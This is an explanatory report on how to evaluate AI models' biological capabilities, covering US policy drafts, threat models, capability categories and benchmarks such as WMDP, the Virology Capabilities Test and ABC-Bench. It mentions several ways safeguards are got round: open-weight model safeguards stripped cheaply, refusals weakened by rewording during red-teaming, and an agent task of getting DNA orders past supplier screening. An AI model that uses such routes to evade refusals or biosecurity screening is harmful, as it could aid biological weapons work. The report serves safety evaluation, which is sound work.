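# Standards for evaluating the biological capabilities of AI models: what to measure, how to test it and who should take part

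## What is an AI-biology evaluation standard, and why do people want one?

A biological capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do in biology, or help a person do, to judge the risk the model poses. Some tests use exam-style questions, while others have a person do laboratory work with advice from a chatbot. AI companies and governments run them because the knowledge that speeds up vaccine research could also help someone make a weapon. An evaluation standard would be an agreed document on how to run and report these tests, so that results from different companies can be compared. As of December 2026, the United States has draft guidelines, company frameworks and several proposals, but there is no known adopted standard for this kind of test.

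### The models and the worry

"AI model" here covers two kinds of software. General-purpose models, mostly large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from broad collections of text, including biology, and answer in text. Biological AI models learn from data such as DNA or protein sequences and usually output another sequence, a structure or a prediction. One example is ESM3, a family of protein models released in June 2024. It was trained on 2.78 billion proteins, according to *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a comment on draft federal guidance by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a biosecurity research group. An expert can tell whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous by reading it, but often can't tell whether a protein sequence is dangerous by looking at it.

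The two kinds of model also raise different fears. In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, Hopkins writes that language models mainly increase the number of people who could make a weapon, whereas some biological models could also increase the maximum harm a weapon could do. She adds that this distinction is becoming less clear because language models can now operate biological models directly.

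Both kinds are "dual-use", meaning the same ability can be used for good or harm. *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), a request for information from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists drug discovery and precision medicine among the benefits, and the design of more virulent pathogens among the dangers. A high score on a biology test can therefore be a sign of usefulness to drug developers as well as a sign of danger.

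Biosecurity guards against deliberate misuse, while biosafety guards against accidents. The difference matters for test design because someone hiding their purpose behaves differently from a well-meaning researcher who overlooks a hazard. In its comment on NIST's draft guidance, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked NIST either to cover accidents or to state that it meant only deliberate misuse. NIST limited its next draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), to deliberate misuse, though in the appendix on chemistry and biology it still invites organisations to consider unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise.

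A capability is something a model can do or help with. A safeguard is a measure the developer uses to limit users' access to that capability, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its answers. Risk depends on both, and also on who wants to cause harm, what money and skill they have, and what obstacles they face.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, show why a test of safeguards cannot replace a test of capability. In an interview published as RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra describes her team's study of several such models. The team found that their capabilities were close to those of the leading models and that removing their safeguards was easy and cheap. Testing them only with the safeguards in place would have revealed almost nothing about what they could do for someone willing to modify them.

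But someone with a capable model without safeguards would still have more to do before they could carry out an attack. Guerra calls getting information out of a model one small step on a long pathway, with technical, operational and motivational barriers along the way. Nobody can test the whole pathway, and NIST notes that realistically imitating a malicious actor may be too dangerous or unethical. Evaluators therefore test parts of the pathway and infer the rest. NIST also asks them to consider "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to existing risk, because a malicious actor may have other tools that work better.

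### What a standard can fix

The word "standard" can refer to documents with at least five different purposes, and people who agree that biology needs a standard may not have the same purpose in mind.

A standard can fix what a term means. In the United States, for example, food labelled "gluten-free" must contain less than 20 parts per million of gluten. AI-biology has no definitions this settled. In its comment on the first NIST draft, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security defined biological AI models as systems that include biological information, data and outputs. By March 2025 the center was defining them as models that can aid the analysis, prediction or generation of biological sequences, structures or functions (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). NIST used nearly the same words in its request for information, but added chemistry and limited the definition to "novel"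 sequences, structures and functions.

Definitions matter because they determine which models get tested. The now-revoked executive order behind the NIST guidance counted a model as a "dual-use foundation model" only if it had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). Many biological models are far smaller, and NIST acknowledged in its second draft that smaller, specialised models can also be misused but fall outside the guidance.

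A standard can set a test method. Carmakers, for example, measure fuel economy by running every car through the same pattern of speeds on rollers. For an AI model, the method would specify the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and whether its safeguards are on. A standard can also set rules for reporting, just as nutrition labels list the same items in the same units on every box of cereal. A developer might have to state which version of a model it tested and what it compared the result with.

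A standard can also set a threshold, which for AI would be the level of capability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. Measurement alone cannot settle how much risk a society should accept. The legal alcohol limit for drivers, for example, rests on evidence about impairment, but legislators chose the number. Finally, a standard can set out how to check compliance, as when an inspector uses a measuring can to test whether a petrol pump dispenses a full litre. For AI, an outside evaluator might repeat the developer's tests or go through its records.

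A single document doesn't have to do all five jobs. But reliable measurement needs to come before limits, because a limit has little effect if nobody can tell whether a model exceeds it.

### The Johns Hopkins proposal

That ordering is the backbone of a proposal that the Johns Hopkins center sent to the US government on 15 March 2025. The government had asked for suggestions for its coming AI Action Plan. The main request of Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025), in *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment*, was that the US AI Safety Institute, or its equivalent, develop ways to evaluate models for biosecurity vulnerabilities, with input from the private and public sectors and with standards as the eventual aim. (The institute was the government's AI testing centre, part of NIST. It became CAISI in June 2025 and has since become CAISSI.)

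They argue that nobody can meet a standard until someone can reliably measure the capability or risk it concerns, so they wanted the institute to make measurement its highest priority, with standards to come later.

The government would also have to say which risks matter. Hopkins and colleagues wanted it to start with capabilities that could lead to a national or global mass-casualty event, and listed seven "capabilities of concern" from an expert meeting in summer 2024. They did not consider the list complete. The institute would extend it with outside help, decide which models should take which tests, and advise developers on how to match precautions to risk.

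This would produce a shared set of ready-made tests, which they call a Capability of Concern Evaluation Suite. The tests would work on a range of models and be automated where feasible. Some parts already exist, such as Inspect, the UK AI Safety Institute's software for running evaluations. They suggest that some of the tests biologists use to measure how well biological models perform could also be used for security. They acknowledge that question-and-answer tests built for language models do not work on biological models, which do not output ordinary language. The suite would need regular revision as the technology changed.

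The last element is third-party evaluators, outside organisations that the institute would certify as competent to run the tests. This would keep the institute from becoming a bottleneck, and companies wouldn't each have to invent their own tests. Hopkins and colleagues also saw a use for a trusted public body as an intermediary between developers, who may need to test how their AI agents (systems that take a series of actions towards a goal) behave together. Commercial secrecy makes such tests awkward for rivals to arrange themselves.

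Their reasons vary in strength, and the best is a complaint from AI companies. In a meeting the center held with leading developers, and in its work with the safety institute's consortium, companies consistently said it would be useful for government to signal which biosecurity risks they should evaluate for. Government had not indicated which types of threat mattered most or how much risk of misuse was tolerable. This is the center's paraphrase, not the companies' own testimony, but it fits with NIST's statement two months earlier that information about some of these risks is closely guarded and that a developer may lack access to the expertise it needs.

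Hopkins and colleagues also claim that a narrow suite would burden industry less than broad testing. A nervous company told only to guard against biological risk in general might run dozens of slow, expensive evaluations, many of them aimed at minor harms. That is plausible, but they give no costs for either approach. Hopkins later observed that the leading companies were already largely doing the broad, costly testing. If so, a narrow suite would save them money only if somebody with authority said that passing it was enough. A narrow suite would also miss any harmful capability it doesn't cover. Hopkins and colleagues reply that nobody can test for every harmful capability anyway, and that the government can add to the list when there is reason to.

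The weakest argument for a standard is commercial. Hopkins and colleagues note that the leading companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and they expect testing to build the same kind of trust in AI. But large firms can more easily afford screening, so it may not be what made them leaders.

One way they suggest funding the institute is to update a Senate bill that, by their account, authorised between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year. That seems a small budget for a body meant to develop the tests, keep them current and certify the people who run them.

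### The American path since 2024

The safety institute had already started parts of this work. It released a first draft of its misuse guidance, NIST AI 800-1, in July 2024, and published the request for information on chemical and biological models on 4 October that year. It asked what tests existed for such models, whether methods built for other AI could be adapted to them, how far one method could work for different types of model, and how to involve outside experts in the assessment. The named contact was Stephanie Guerra, who now leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology. Responses were due on 3 December, the date on the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024). The request imposed no requirements, but it put on the public record that testing biological models was still an open problem.

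NIST published the second draft of AI 800-1 in January 2025, after comments from more than 70 experts, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The draft contains voluntary guidelines with seven objectives, from identifying possible misuse to disclosing how a developer manages it. One new appendix sorts tests by setting (from written questions to physical laboratory work), by who or what grades them, and by how closely the task resembles real misuse. Another covers chemical and biological risk and divides the work between developers, who know their models, and government agencies, which know about threat actors and past incidents. NIST left how to combine the two kinds of knowledge to future work.

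The draft provides some of what a standard needs, with a glossary, a menu of test methods and advice on disclosure. But it does not require everyone to use the same method, and organisations may meet the objectives however they think appropriate, so two developers could both follow it and still produce results that can't be compared.

The White House released the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, according to R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan*. In Hopkins's summary of the plan's biosecurity provisions, CAISI is to work with the developers of leading models to evaluate them for national security risks. It is also to build and update evaluations with security agencies and research institutions. NIST and other science agencies are to support the science of measuring AI models, and CAISI is to bring together federal agencies and researchers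 at least twice a year to share what they learn about building evaluations.

Much of this matches what the center had asked for on methods. The provisions she lists don't include a biosecurity standard, and she comments that the voluntary standards CAISI helps industry develop *should* include one. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) put the section on national security evaluations first among the plan's promising parts, but cautioned that its value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

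Progress on standards has been slow since. Digital Policy Alert's timeline in *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* shows NIST processing comments on AI 800-1 from 15 March 2025 and lists no final version. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on 16 November, covers federal policies, company frameworks and pending bills but names no adopted standard for evaluating what AI models can do in biology. It is a short briefing, not an exhaustive search, but it would probably have included an adopted federal standard.

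The government has mostly regulated activities related to AI models rather than the models themselves. A July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research covers work that would turn a dangerous computer-generated design into a real organism, but generally doesn't cover purely computational research. In November the White House set rules for screening synthetic DNA orders and assigned NIST to write the standards and test protocols. The screening rules apply to suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily to AI model developers.

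The testing centre has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its partnership with Scale AI has produced a first benchmark, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes as 600 questions on dual-use chemistry. The partnership has not yet produced a biology benchmark, and it may not. In October 2026 President Trump also announced a White House "Super Intelligence Force", whose remit includes both biosecurity and standards, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The force has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due in early 2027 unless the White House extends its work.

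## Which biological capabilities should a standard measure?

Anyone writing a biology benchmark must first decide what to measure. "Biological risk" is too vague to test, because a test needs a task, someone to attempt it and a way to score the attempt. Turning a general fear into a test requires several choices on which reasonable people disagree.

### From a feared outcome to a test

Evaluators start with an outcome, such as an outbreak that kills a very large number of people. A threat model then describes who could cause it, through which broad steps, and where an AI model could help. Evaluators use the threat model to pick a capability the AI model would need for its help to matter, and they design a test for it. Each choice narrows the question, so the result applies only to the path they chose.

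The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows each step from identifying a threat to testing for it. Beam's developers feared a high-harm biological weapon and assumed that a novice would seek it. They therefore chose to measure whether the model could help a novice plan the reconstruction of a virus. They ran a trial with 20 participants, comparing a pre-launch version of Beam with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Nobody did any laboratory work. The developers concluded that neither model gives novices material help, though they warned that the results were not statistically significant and included a large outlier. A trial that small could easily miss a real effect, so the conclusion is too strong. Even a much bigger trial of the same design would not show how much Beam could help a trained virologist.

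In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang (2026) cites this example in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, and complains that developers routinely leave their assumptions about the adversary implicit or inconsistent. Zhang wants evaluators to write down six things about the assumed adversary before they test: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers similarly register their analysis plan before a trial. A standard could require this written profile with little extra work, and without settling which adversary matters most.

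The threat model also shapes the choice of tasks. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for AI agents, recommends basing threat models on past bioterrorist attempts as well as on what new technology may allow. It also finds tasks most informative when each matches one step in a pathway to harm, because the scores can then be combined into an estimate for the whole pathway. For example, a model that succeeded at each of five steps 80% of the time would complete all five only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that each is tried only once, but a real person could repeat a failed step or ask someone else.

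### Helping novices and helping experts

A model might help unskilled people do what experts already can, or it might help experts do what nobody could do before. Some developers combine both capabilities in one threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes such a threshold from G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. A model crosses it by enabling someone with introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or by facilitating the design of novel weapons with much greater potential for damage. If G42 announced only that a model had crossed the threshold, outsiders wouldn't know which of the two it could do.

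Testing whether a model helps novices requires a different method from testing whether it helps experts go further. For novices, evaluators can compare people who use the model with people who have only the internet, and experts can grade the attempts because they already know how to do the task. For experts, the comparison has to be with the best methods they already have, and there may be no known correct answer to grade against. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone currently has to make and test a new genetic sequence or protein to learn whether it works. With a dangerous design, that creates a risk of accidents. The US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which use something harmless instead.

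Doing well on one test is weak evidence that a model will do well on the other. A chatbot that brings a beginner up to the level of a competent student may be no use to a virologist, and a beginner may be baffled by a biological AI model that would save a virologist months. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes how even its reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, got lost in the results after looking up a half-remembered protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures. But language models can now operate such tools, so testing either kind of model alone could miss what the two can do together.

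The distinction also matters for deciding how to respond to test results. Cutting off access to materials and information may be enough to stop a lone individual, according to RAND (2026), but a well-funded group or state is harder to stop and may respond more to higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught.

### The case for putting pandemics first

A group centred on the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has made the most developed argument about which capabilities to test. It appeared first in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2024 preprint by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, and then in a journal article the following year. The argument has four premises.

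Evaluators cannot test models for every possible biological accident or misdeed. In the preprint, Pannu and colleagues called this an "infeasibly large challenge" and added that too much science would be lost in the attempt. In the article, they call it a significant challenge. The milder claim is easier to defend and is enough for their argument, because any limit on time and money forces evaluators to prioritize some tests over others.

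The worst outcomes matter most in deciding what to measure. A toxin or a non-contagious pathogen can hurt large groups, but only those exposed to it, while a contagious pathogen can keep spreading. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, warns that the release of an engineered agent could do as much damage as COVID-19, or much more (NTI, 2025).

Evaluators should test for capabilities, not knowledge of particular pathogens or attack scenarios. Lists of pathogens are easy to follow, but they go out of date, and biologists increasingly combine parts of different organisms. Pannu and colleagues cite a National Academies panel that thought it futile to predict exactly how future terrorists or hostile states would misuse biology.

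Testing should come before release, while the developer can still change the model or restrict access to it. This matters most for open-weight models, which the developer can't recall once their weights are public.

They therefore conclude that evaluators should test first, and before a model's release, for capabilities that could make it possible, faster or easier to create something that causes a pandemic in humans or a similar event in animals, plants or the environment.

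The second premise is the weak point because it concerns how bad an outcome would be, not how likely it is. The third is also less simple than it looks. The preprint's stated motivation is to find out whether a capability meaningfully increases the number of bad actors who can use AI for high-consequence misuse. Estimating that number requires assumptions about who those people are and what they can already do. A capability test therefore has to specify an adversary of the kind Zhang describes, even if it doesn't name a pathogen.

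The preprint lists seven categories of capability:

- making an agent or toxin more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine
- conferring resistance to prevention or treatment, or helping an agent evade detection
- increasing stability, transmissibility or the ability to disseminate an agent
- altering which hosts or tissues an agent affects
- making a host population more susceptible
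- generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent.

Pannu and colleagues did not derive the list from tests of AI models. They took the categories from US policy on "dual-use research of concern", meaning life sciences research that someone could directly misapply to cause broad harm, and wrote examples of emerging AI capabilities beside each one. (The center's March 2025 submission to the government also lists seven capabilities, but credits them to an expert meeting, so the two lists may not match.)

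Borrowing the policy's categories avoids years of argument, since scientists and officials have already debated them. But the policy covers toxins as well as contagious pathogens, so the seven categories alone don't prioritize pandemic risks. The journal article addresses this by using a 2024 version of the policy with thirteen categories, four of which concern pathogens with pandemic potential. Pannu and colleagues want all thirteen assessed, starting with those four: transmissibility in humans, virulence in humans, evasion of human immunity, and generating or reconstituting a potential pandemic pathogen.

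When the article appeared, only one of its AI examples, in the category of immune evasion, had been fully realised and scientifically validated. A category such as "increases transmissibility" also does not specify a task for evaluators to set or a score for them to compare. The group says the next step is to turn the categories into standardised evaluations.

### Starting from the attacker instead

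*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) starts from what an attacker would need to do. Its Bacterial Biothreat Schema divides an attack into 9 categories of activity, from deciding to seek a biological weapon to avoiding discovery. The categories contain 27 elements, which contain 117 tasks. The tasks are broken down into queries, which are questions an adversary might ask, and the queries into prompts, which are the exact words given to an AI model.

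Ten biosecurity experts helped draw up the schema and identify the tasks. They classed each task as essential or merely helpful, and as technical, operational or a mixture. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote 2,991 queries. The team included beginners because they ask different questions from specialists. It then removed duplicates, queries that were easy to answer without AI, and queries that applied to terrorism in general, which left 1,361.

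Grouping a benchmark's questions by task would reveal capabilities that a single overall score can hide. Suppose a model gets 75% of the questions wrong, but the 25% it gets right together explain how to complete one important task. The low overall score would be misleadingly reassuring.

The group also argues that existing benchmarks give too little weight to low-skilled attackers, who are more likely to attempt an attack, have more to gain from AI help and can still do substantial harm. Much of what these attackers need is outside laboratory biology. Production, the category closest to ordinary laboratory work, contains only 20 of the 117 tasks, which shows how much a test limited to laboratory knowledge would leave out, although some tasks are much harder than others.

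A later paper, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), tested 1,010 prompts built on the schema. Fifteen experts rated one model's answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, likely acceptance by users, and hazard to the public. Such ratings contain more information than a multiple-choice score but take far longer to produce.

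The two approaches have almost opposite gaps. Nearly all of the seven categories concern changing a pathogen, a toxin or its effect on a host, while in the bacterial schema, modifying the agent is one optional element out of 27. A standard built on the categories could flag a protein model that helps an expert increase transmissibility, even if that model contains no information about terrorism, but could miss a chatbot that helps a small group with buying, planning and secrecy. A standard built on the schema would be more likely to flag the chatbot and miss the protein model.

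The schema has other gaps. It covers only bacteria, though Ackerman and colleagues intend to extend it to viruses, and it doesn't account for language models connected to biological AI models or automated laboratories. They also set aside queries about terrorism in general, which removed some of the operational help they consider important, though they may use those queries in other benchmarks. They acknowledge that, as far as they know, none of the people involved has ever planned a biological attack, so the schema may miss something a real attacker would think of.

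The full task list could also serve as a blueprint, so the group shares it only with vetted users. The high-level categories that Pannu and colleagues use are easier to publish and debate.

### Smaller attacks and accidents

One objection to putting pandemics first is that smaller attacks are more likely and also kill people. The historical record partly supports the claim that they are more likely. According to Transformer, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest bioweapon attack in modern US history. But attacks of any size are extremely rare, even though the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. Few people with the skill to carry out an attack seem to want to. We can't tell from this record what would happen if people who do want to cause harm suddenly had the skill.

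Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that their order differs from normal biosafety practice, which gives more attention to common, less serious risks. They defend it on the grounds of how much harm a contagious pathogen could cause, which can outweigh a very large difference in probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small attack would kill 10 people and a pandemic 10 million. A model that raised the yearly chance of the small attack by 10 percentage points would add one expected death a year, whereas raising the yearly chance of the pandemic by one in a million would add ten.

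But no evaluation could detect a change of one in a million, so the case for putting pandemics first rests on a judgement about severity that test results can't directly confirm or refute. It is a good reason to test for pandemic capabilities first, but not to test only for them, especially when trials like Beam's already use novices and could be adapted to smaller attacks. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, told Transformer that the operational side of bioweapon development is less well understood than the laboratory work, which is another reason to keep the schema's non-laboratory tasks.

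The other objection is that focusing on attackers neglects accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026, observes that laboratory accidents are a persistent and well-documented source of harm. AI is letting more people attempt advanced biological work, which may raise the total risk. GovAI is particularly concerned about "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories, who mean no harm, or whose intentions are unclear, but who work at the edge of normal safety rules.

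Part of this objection is mistaken. In the preprint, Pannu and colleagues wanted evaluations to determine whether a model makes high-consequence harm more likely "regardless of human intent". A test of whether a model can make a pathogen more transmissible gives the same result whether the user is a terrorist or a careless student. GovAI describes biosafety as a foundation for work on the most catastrophic risks, not a substitute for it. Its four priority measures are also mostly outside the scope of a capability test: safety certification for users of high-risk models, a registry of incidents and near misses, attention to biosafety from insurers and funders, and containment standards for automated laboratories.

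A standard would also benefit from testing whether a model points out hazards the user hasn't noticed, since a well-meaning user may not know that an experiment is dangerous and so won't ask. Evaluators could include such a hazard in a request and record whether the model mentions it. Neither the seven categories nor a schema built around attackers covers this. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* treats deliberate attacks and accidents during legitimate research as separate scenarios with separate steps, and a standard could sensibly do the same.

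### Ranking two capabilities

Suppose the writers of a standard can afford to develop only one test. It could measure whether a model can help a novice produce a known, non-contagious agent or whether a model can help an expert make a pathogen more transmissible. The writers score each capability from 1 to 5 on three criteria. The scores here are invented, but there are reasons for them.

| Capability | Severity | Change due to AI | Ease of measurement |
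|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a novice produce a known, non-contagious agent | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Helping an expert make a pathogen more transmissible | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The novice capability gets a 4 for change because recent assessments put models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. It is also fairly easy to measure, since experts know what a correct answer looks like. The expert capability gets a 3 for change, which may soon be too low. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes models that increasingly predict results researchers once needed animal experiments to obtain. The expert capability scores badly on measurement because checking a new design requires laboratory work.

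| Weights (severity / change / ease) | Novice capability | Expert capability |
|---|---|---|
| one third each | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 60% / 20% / 20% | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 20% / 40% / 40% | 3.6 | 3.0 |

With equal weights, the expert and novice capabilities tie. If the writers give more weight to severity, the expert capability ranks first, and if they give more weight to the other two criteria, the novice capability does, even though the scores stay the same.

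Someone who wants to prioritize pandemics would probably object to the severity scale before the weights. Scoring a pandemic 5 and a local attack 2 implies that the pandemic is two and a half times as bad, when it could be many thousands of times as bad. Measuring severity in deaths would make it dominate the other criteria under almost any weights.

Ease of measurement also shouldn't be added to the same score, because being hard to test doesn't make a danger smaller. If only severity and change are counted, with equal weight, the expert capability leads by 4 to 3. The writers could then reasonably include the novice test in the standard now, because it is closer to ready, and spend their development money on the expert test.

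## How are general-purpose models tested today, and what does each test show?

Evaluators can test for a biological capability in several ways, which differ in cost and in how much they can prove. A short taxonomy from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop leading AI models, sorts the main types of biology test by method and by domain, meaning the kind of ability tested.

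The Forum names three methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators can give to any number of models, usually with automatic scoring. In red-teaming, people probe a model freely and change their approach as they see how it responds. A controlled study compares people with and without the model, so it measures the effect on people and not the model's own performance. Benchmarks are the most common. The Forum listed 18 public documents that describe or mention biology tests, and by its labels 12 involved benchmarks, six involved red-teaming and six involved controlled studies. (Some used two methods.)

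The four domains are general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge and automated processes. Scientific reasoning includes research skills such as reviewing literature or interpreting a figure. Hazardous knowledge means the detail someone would need for a particular step towards a weapon, including the practical know-how to fix a step that fails. "Automated processes" covers whether a model can carry out a step itself as well as explain it. A model could do well in one domain and badly in another, so a claim that it "passed its biology evaluation" means little unless the developer says which domain the evaluation covered.

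### Question benchmarks

A question benchmark costs far more to write than to run. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, spent more than $200,000 on 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, or roughly $50 a question. WMDP stands for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy". The team left out sensitive information so that they could publish the questions, and tested knowledge close to it as a proxy. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

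Li and colleagues argued that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. WMDP scores were therefore better evidence that a model couldn't help with misuse than that it could, which was useful only while some models still scored low.

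A high score on WMDP's biology questions is now almost no guide to how dangerous a leading model is, because any leading model would be expected to get one. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores between 78% and 86% for four openly available models on the 1,273 questions, where random guessing would get 25%. The top two scores differ by 0.1 percentage points, and each has a margin of error of nearly two points. WMDP is still useful in research on removing hazardous knowledge from models, where researchers are looking for a fall in the score.

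LAB-Bench, another benchmark from 2024, was built to measure usefulness more than danger. Its tasks are ordinary parts of biology research, such as finding a fact in a paper, reading a figure or working out why a laboratory protocol failed. Models have also come close to the maximum score, or passed human level, on several parts of this benchmark, so Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) built a successor, *LABBench2*, with more than 1,900 tasks.

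LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench, is harder mainly because it is more realistic. LAB-Bench used multiple-choice questions and supplied the relevant figure, whereas many of the new tasks have no answer options, and some require the model to find the right paper first. Scores were 26 to 46 percentage points lower, depending on the model and type of task. Some of the drop must come from the new questions, but a drop that large on similar skills suggests that the convenient format accounted for a good part of the earlier scores.

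### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is probably the closest thing to a shared biology test. TakeOverBench tracks models' scores on it in *Biological weapons development* because Anthropic describes the test as shared across the major companies through the Frontier Model Forum. SecureBio designed the VCT to measure what virologists learn from colleagues rather than from textbooks. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and the test-taker has to say what went wrong or what to do next.

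According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Each expert had at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was just under six. SecureBio recruited many of them at a virology conference, having found that the project was hard to explain in a cold email. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then discarded questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left 322, of which 221 include an image. (AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* puts the number of virologists at 57. The gap may be contributors whose questions didn't survive the review, but that is a guess.)

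For the human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists only questions in the areas they had named as their strongest, and they averaged 22.1%. SecureBio compared each model with each expert on the questions that expert had answered, and OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts. The table gives scores on the whole test, all from SecureBio except Claude Opus 4.5's, which comes from TakeOverBench.

| Test-taker | Released or tested | VCT score |
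|---|---|---|
| Individual virologists, in their own areas | 2025 | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release version) | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |

The experts' score looks very low for people answering questions about their own work. The scoring may be part of the reason, because SecureBio's multiple-response format requires test-takers to select every correct option, and someone who knows most of the answer can still get the question wrong. SecureBio's explanation is that each answer represents the consensus of a few virologists, and that individuals are worse at finding that consensus than it had expected. A model trained on papers, forums and patents has learned from something like the advice of hundreds of specialists.

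If so, a fairer human comparison would be a group of virologists who can talk to each other. In March 2025, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio $37,000 to measure how well such a group performs. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models are on a par with teams of top virologists, which is less dramatic than a score more than double the average for individual virologists.

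The same article reports scores of 55% to 61% for those models. SecureBio's posts confirm that the test has 322 questions and that experts score 22%, but they don't confirm that range. In April 2026, SecureBio said GPT-5.5's score of 52.0% was higher than that of any other leading model it had tested. The scores may differ because people ran the test differently. SecureBio also scores a text-only version, and its figure of about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol is for the model without Codex, OpenAI's software for running it as an agent. Other scores come from developers, such as the self-reported, unverified score for one model on LLM Stats' benchmark page, *Virology Capabilities Test*. SecureBio's own figures are safer to quote than developers' scores or the article's range.

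The VCT provides fairly strong evidence that leading models pick out the experts' agreed answer to practical virology problems more often than individual experts do. SecureBio points out that the test doesn't measure how hazardous a model is, because it covers standard techniques that researchers use every day. A good written answer also doesn't show that a beginner could act on it in a laboratory.

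### Red-teaming by experts

A benchmark tests only what its writers thought to ask about. Red-teaming is more flexible. In SecureBio's April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5, three scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours in conversation with two pre-release versions of the model to learn which dual-use questions it would answer and how far its knowledge went. They had no fixed questions, and they judged the answers themselves.

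They found that the model tended to discuss risky topics conceptually and leave out practical detail. They thought this would probably limit how much it could help novices, but an experienced person might still benefit from advice on research direction or on where a project was likely to get stuck. They also found that rewording a request could weaken the model's refusals.

When the testers gave the model a set of samples and a research aim, it proposed experiments that largely matched those in an unpublished follow-up study. This would be hard to observe with a benchmark. The model is very unlikely to have seen the study in training, so the match is decent evidence of reasoning rather than recall, though it is a single case that the testers chose themselves.

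Red-teaming works best for showing that a model can give dangerous help. If experts don't get such help, they may not have asked in the right way, and 22 hours is a short time compared with what a determined person could spend. Red-teaming is also a poor way to compare models, because another team might judge the same answers differently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* sensibly suggests that red-teamers find and prioritise risks, which others can then measure more systematically.

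### Tasks for AI agents

Models increasingly work as agents that search the web, write code and use specialist software, so a question-and-answer test may miss much of what they can do. The Forum classes agent tests as benchmarks, but they require the evaluator to build a working environment as well as a set of questions.

*ABC-Bench* has three tasks: designing pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join together, getting a DNA order past suppliers' screening, and writing code for a robot that handles liquids. Each model attempts each task ten times. Software checks the results against preset criteria, which makes the scoring more reproducible than a human grader's opinion.

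Measuring the human baseline is the slow part of the test. Biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience had up to five hours for each task and earned $200 for each one they finished. They worked 175 hours in total, and their fees must have come to around $7,000. Their average scores on the three tasks were 33%, 22% and 20%, and every model tested beat the median expert on all three. Some models got perfect scores on the DNA design and robot tasks, which have published methods. The models did worst on the screening task, which has none.

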